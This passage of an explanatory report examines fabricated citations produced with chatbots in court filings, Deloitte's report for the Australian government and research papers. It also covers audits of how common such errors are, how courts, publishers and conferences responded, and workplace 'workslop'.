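Some lawyers have filed fabricated citations more than once. The plaintiff's lead lawyer in Mississippi apologized to Aycock in January 2026. Two months later, she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. She had not yet been penalized in Mississippi but knew that a penalty was likely. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for a campaign group who, after getting caught, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. In Pfefferkorn's sample, five lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days.

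Repeat offenders don't show how most lawyers respond to sanctions. If a lawyer starts checking citations after reading about a sanction or being fined, the database doesn't record the change. Judges may also examine a known offender's filings more closely, which would make repeat errors easier to find.

The overall numbers are no more conclusive. Recorded cases multiplied for more than two years after the widely reported fine that Castel imposed, but chatbot use also grew, and cases might have increased even faster without sanctions. The apparent decline in 2026 came as some penalties rose and models improved, and Charlotin mainly credits the models. Better evidence might come from comparing similar courts before and after one of them raised its penalties, using a random sample of filings that researchers had checked themselves.

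A lawyer's incentive to check citations depends on both the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $200, that an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing a fabricated case, and that courts catch and punish one in five briefs that contain one. A $5,000 fine would then cost the lawyer an average of $100 per unchecked brief, less than the cost of checking. Raising the fine to $15,500 would increase that average to $310, while keeping the fine at $5,000 but catching half of the bad briefs would increase it to $250. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and career would add to each of these averages.

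This calculation holds only if lawyers know the risk. Schwartz said he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case, and the New Mexico lawyer said he hadn't understood how much it could invent. Judges don't always believe such claims, but a fine can't deter someone who really doesn't know the risk. Most people in the database aren't lawyers, so they have no license to lose and may never have heard of these rulings.

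Sanctions can also affect what people do after an error is discovered. In *Fletcher*, the court said it would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a reason to admit errors quickly, though some still try to conceal them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a government lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft he had filed by mistake and didn't disclose that they came from AI.

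### Real cases cited for false claims

Lawyers who want to avoid sanctions may use a citation-checking program or a quick search to confirm only that each case exists, which misses real cases that don't support the point they are cited for. Even a check for existence can go wrong, because a fabricated case can have a real case's reference number. The number ChatGPT gave for *Varghese* belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, so a lawyer who looked up the number without comparing the names could have thought the citation was genuine.

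In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs' lawyer used an AI tool to help draft a brief. According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had assigned a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check citations. Five days after he filed the brief, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*).

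The lawyer quickly filed a corrected version. It kept the inaccurate descriptions of what the cases said but removed the quotation marks from the fabricated quotations. Removing the marks made the errors harder to find, because a reader could no longer search the cases for the exact words. The lawyer insisted that the authorities were real. The judge fined him $2,500 and didn't penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

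In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2026), the plaintiff pointed out that a government lawyer's brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented several rulings, and the court confirmed this in its own review. The cited cases were real, so an opponent with less time might have checked only that they existed and missed the errors.

If more lawyers check that the cases they cite exist, the number of recorded AI errors could fall even while the number of citations that don't support the argument stays the same. It is easy to prove that a cited case doesn't exist, and hard to excuse citing it. But lawyers have always disagreed about what real cases mean, so a judge may mistake a false description of a real case for weak advocacy and never mention AI in the ruling.

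## Errors in published reports, research papers and shared documents

Lawyers have a reason to check the cases cited in an opponent's brief, because they gain by reporting an invented one. Readers of a consultant's report or a scientific paper seldom have such a reason to look up the references, and nobody requires them to. They often find errors in these documents by chance, for example when they recognize a name.

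### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for people on welfare. The department published the final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited his colleagues with works they hadn't written, according to Accounting Times. He alerted journalists, Fortune (2025) reports.

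Emails that DEWR later released include a list of errors that a journalist compiled, dated August 22. The report cited two nonexistent books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. A second list followed five days later. The report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and gave the case a reference number that belongs to an unrelated migration case.

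Deloitte explained the errors in a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance. At the end of the project, staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI tool, to shorten a summary of the court case and to "complete and format citations". The errors probably arose then, after the research, in a step that looks clerical. If a draft citation lacks a title or a year, a model asked to complete it may make up a plausible one.

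Errors in the report got past at least two reviews. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. DEWR emails show that three days before the final version was due, a department official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes. Someone had evidently clicked the links, but the citation of Burton Crawford's supposed book didn't have one. In October, Deloitte's chief executive wrote to the head of the department to apologize that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

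After the errors became public, somebody looked up the references one by one. One table from that check covers 45 entries and marks 13 for review. Those 13 include Burton Crawford's supposed book and four sources that the checker couldn't find. Most of the others had smaller faults, such as a wrong date.

The department had agreed to Deloitte using AI to analyze computer code, but not for citations. Its deputy secretary complained that Deloitte had apologized for the errors without telling the department that AI had caused them. At her request, Deloitte repaid the final installment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of its fee of roughly A$440,000. By December 2025 the partner responsible was leaving the firm, and officials said they might seek more money, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

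*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes in the revised report. The department's web page for the report mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings. That may be true of findings based on the computer code, but the journalist pointed out that Deloitte had supported a point about software design with the article in which Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

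### Other corrections

A similar clerical step led the journal *PNAS* to retract a commentary on the aging brain in July 2026. The two authors had a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in a medical database, and asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn them into full references. According to Li and Mei (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), most of the dozen or more references in the published commentary can't be found in public databases. An ID number contains no information about a paper's title or authors, so a model that doesn't look up the number has to guess them. Ordinary reference software copies these details from the database record.

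Fake references have also appeared in documents by journal editors and governments. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an opinion piece on academic freedom by the editors of one of its education journals, who couldn't explain how several fake references had got into it (Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026)). In the United States, officials played down fake citations in a prominent report on children's health, according to an article in *Science* cited in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

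### How many research papers cite invented work

Several teams have run citation-checking programs on large numbers of papers, then looked up the unmatched references by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) did this for three language technology conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes a scan that GPTZero, an AI detection company, ran on papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) covers four other computer science conferences.

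Two audits checked references in journals. *Nature*'s news team had the company Grounded AI rank more than 4,000 publications by how suspicious their references looked, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand (Naddaf and Quill, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, 2026). In *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published a much larger audit of biomedical papers, summarized in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

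| Audit | Publications covered | Share with at least one apparently invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 conference papers, 2024 and 2025 | 0.3% in 2024, 2.6% in 2025 |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 NeurIPS papers, 2025 | 1.1% |
| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | Papers from four conferences, 2025 | 2% to 6% |
| Naddaf and Quill | More than 4,000 publications from five large publishers, 2025 | About 1.6% |
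| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 0.04% in 2023, 0.2% in 2025, 0.4% in early 2026 |

These estimates use different definitions, and the 2% to 6% range includes real papers with reworded titles. The 1.6% figure is probably too low, because Grounded AI's tool flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand.

Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references were invented by trying to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real publications. Until late 2022, a stable share failed to match because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. The researchers counted any later increase in that share as invented references. By August 2025 these made up 0.39% of references on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN,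 which is mainly for social science and law. The researchers put the total for 2025 at about 147,000. Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references, so readers can't avoid the problem by ignoring a few obviously bad papers.

The two largest audits disagree widely, although both cover PubMed Central. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references on average, so their rate of 0.27% implies roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 at the end of 2025, but they left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed ID (HealthDay, 2026). Invented papers usually have no ID, so their audit probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors have started citing more real work that the databases don't cover. The true figure for PubMed Central may lie well between the two, but both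 audits found a steep rise after chatbots became common.

### Real references that look fake

Audits can also mistake real citations for fabricated ones. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a real source. In November he replaced that figure with 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) explains that his software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real identifiers look invented. He traced 731 of the 939 citations he had called phantoms to the papers' source files, and none of those was fabricated.

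His first audit had also missed most of the actual fabrications. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references. Two of the 13 had the correct arXiv number of a real paper but altered titles and authors, so a check that only confirmed the number would have passed them. İlter's software compared authors' names but flagged only two of the nine references that mixed details of real papers. He found the other seven by reading the entries.

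Other audits produced false alarms too. Of the 100 publications that Naddaf and Quill describe as most suspicious, 65 had at least one reference that the reporters couldn't trace to a real publication, 22 had only genuine references and 13 were unclear. Some of the unclear ones cited regional journals in languages other than English, so authors who work in those languages may face more false accusations. Topaz and colleagues' software was correct for 91% of the references it flagged as fabricated. If that rate holds for all 4,046 flagged references, about 360 of them are real.

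An author can usually refute a false alarm in minutes by producing the cited paper. A false alarm is more dangerous when a conference or journal acts on the software's result without asking the author, or when auditors publicly name papers before anyone has checked them.

### How publishers, conferences and arXiv responded

Some conferences have rejected papers over nonexistent references. The organizers of ACL 2026, a large conference on language technology, found such references in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. Software flagged suspect references, experts checked each one, and the organizers then rejected the papers. According to an update to the ACL statement, the authors have to go through the normal resubmission process. ICLR, another conference, had GPTZero screen more than 700,000 citations in papers submitted for 2026. The software flagged 9,000 of them for checking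 by hand, and the organizers rejected papers with confirmed fabrications.

The 53 affected NeurIPS papers were already published. Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, asks whether such papers deserve retraction or only correction, and what one invented reference reveals about the rest of a paper. The answer depends on how the reference got there. A chatbot can introduce errors into a reference list while formatting it, even if the experiment is sound. But Topaz and colleagues also found a 2025 article on a surgical technique in which 60% of the 30 references they checked were invented, and it is hard to see how its authors could have read the evidence they cited.

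Journals' rules on hallucinated references in new submissions vary. Springer Nature withdraws any submission found to contain them, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow authors to revise the paper if the errors don't affect its conclusions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She doesn't let the authors resubmit.

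Journals have done much less about papers they have already published. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected, but he said this around the time the audit appeared, so some journals may not have known about the errors yet. But according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026), a Springer Nature journal still hadn't updated one article in November 2026, a year after publishing it. The article credits a cofounder of Retraction Watch with a *Nature* article that doesn't exist.

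arXiv suspends authors for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as references to nonexistent papers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible. In some cases, authors who return must first get their work through peer review elsewhere, typically three times, before arXiv lifts the restriction, CERN Courier (2026) reports. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

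Before the policy, arXiv's moderators rejected papers with invented references more often than other papers, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references still appeared on the site. Peer review also removed few invented references. The researchers compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published versions and found that 85% of the unmatched references remained.

### Citation errors before chatbots

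*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned long before chatbots that the sources cited in medical writing were "occasionally even imaginary". Invented references seem to have been rare, but citing sources that did not support the claims was common.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical texts with the sources cited for them. The studies covered about 32,000 claims from 1984 to 2022. Of these, 16.9% misrepresented the source, including 8.0% that did so seriously. In one study, an example of a serious error was citing a source for a claim about a memory disorder that the source never mentioned. An example of a minor error was describing "42 abscesses in 40 patients" as 42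 patients.

The error rate didn't improve over those decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same team, put it at 25.4%. The newer figure of 16.9% is lower because the team changed how it calculated the rate. Authors often cite one source for several claims, and the newer analysis adjusts for this in studies that counted only sources. The new method gives 17.0% for the studies in the older analysis.

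By these figures, a medical paper with 50 references would cite them for about 78 claims, and about six of those would seriously misrepresent the source. At Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central, only about one such paper in seven would contain an invented reference. Chatbots have therefore added a new kind of error to a literature that already misrepresented many of its sources. Whether they have also made misrepresentation more common is unknown, because the studies of quotation accuracy end in 2022.

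The older errors may also do more harm. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, a former law review editor says it is "much worse" to cite a real source for something it doesn't say, because invented references are so obviously wrong. Invented references are obvious only to someone who looks them up, which the NeurIPS reviewers apparently didn't do, but they are still much easier to expose than misused sources.

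The new kind of error, invented references, may also be easier to eliminate. The librarian Aaron Tay tested 100 references from specialized academic search tools and found that almost none were invented, because ordinary code copies the references from a database. Tay adds that the tools still sometimes cite real papers for claims they don't support. In late November, the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The large audits end in February 2026 or earlier, so they can't show whether that is right.

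### When colleagues don't know that AI was used

Most documents go to a colleague or a client rather than a journal or a government website, and the recipient may not know that a chatbot helped write them.

Suppose a manager has time to check 20 of the 100 factual statements in a document. A chatbot supplied 20 of the statements, and the author wrote the other 80. If 5% of the chatbot's statements and 0.5% of the author's are wrong on average, the document will have an average of 1.4 errors, 1 of them from the chatbot. A manager who knows which statements came from the chatbot can check those 20 and examine 71% of the errors, compared with 20% if the manager picks 20 statements at random.

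Not knowing that a chatbot was used also affects how people check a document. A reader who thinks a colleague compiled a reference list by hand expects typing mistakes and dead links, and has little reason to check that the books exist. The official who reported the broken links in Deloitte's footnotes treated them as formatting issues, which was reasonable for anyone who believed that people had written the citations.

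#### Several reviewers and no check

Each person who reviews a document may assume that somebody else has looked up the facts. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 60% of the errors if working alone. If both are just as careful when they share the job, and each catches errors independently of the other, together they will catch 84%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 35%, together they will catch 58%, slightly less than one careful reviewer would.

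Adding reviewers also helps little if each looks up only a few references. Between three and five people reviewed each of the NeurIPS papers. Suppose a paper has 50 references, one of them invented, and four reviewers each look up five at random. The chance that any of them finds the invented one is about 34%. If they all look up the most familiar titles instead, the chance is close to zero. One assistant who looked up all 50 would almost certainly find it. A firm can get the same benefit by naming one person to open every source, as long as someone else also checks that the document makes sense.

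#### One error that looks like two sources

An error becomes harder to catch once somebody copies it. Suppose the client pastes the analyst's growth rate of 6% into a board paper without mentioning the memo. A year later, a colleague checking the 6% finds it in both documents in the company's files. The board paper adds no new evidence because its figure came from the memo, but the two look like separate sources that agree. A chatbot that searches the same files could also cite both as confirmation.

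Google Scholar lists works that other papers cite, even if it has no copy of them, so an invented paper can get its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that they couldn't link to any real publication. They accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so their audit would have missed a fake that enough authors had copied. Future language models may also learn invented titles from the papers that cite them.

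To avoid this, a checker has to trace a figure back to whoever first measured it, instead of counting the documents that repeat it. The colleague with the 6% figure would have to follow it from the board paper to the memo, and then look for a study that the research institute never published.

### Workslop

The earlier estimate of what "workslop" costs employers comes from a survey that Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, an article in *Harvard Business Review*. They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. According to Gizmodo, they argue that workslop moves effort from the sender to the recipient, who has to interpret, correct or redo the work. BetterUp, which helped run the survey, presents its own product as a remedy for workslop.

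Workers estimated that 15.4% of the content they received was workslop, according to Particle.news' *‘Workslop’ Emerges as a Key Drag on Workplace AI, New Research Finds*. Most of it came from colleagues at the same level, and 16% came from managers or other senior staff. The 15.4% average probably covers only the 40% of workers who had received any workslop in the past month, which would make the share for all workers about 6%. If the average covered all workers, workslop would make up well over a third of the content those 40% received.

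Even then, the survey's figures are hard to reconcile. Its cost estimate equals one and a half two-hour incidents a month per recipient at $60 an hour, or about three at $30. If those incidents were 15.4% of what a worker received, the worker would get only ten to 20 pieces of content a month. That is possible if respondents were thinking only of reports and presentations, but not if they included emails. In that case, they either overestimated the share or ignored most workslop, which would take much less than two hours.

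The survey may also miss the most damaging documents, because they look too good for anyone to call them workslop. Nobody would have called Deloitte's report workslop on a first reading. Polls of managers about the quality of AI-assisted work have the same weakness, since managers can report only faults that somebody noticed.

404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that surveyed recipients of workslop saw the colleagues who sent it as less creative, capable and reliable than before. People who expect that reaction have a good reason not to mention using a chatbot, even for careful work. If they don't mention it, the recipient can't tell which statements most need checking.
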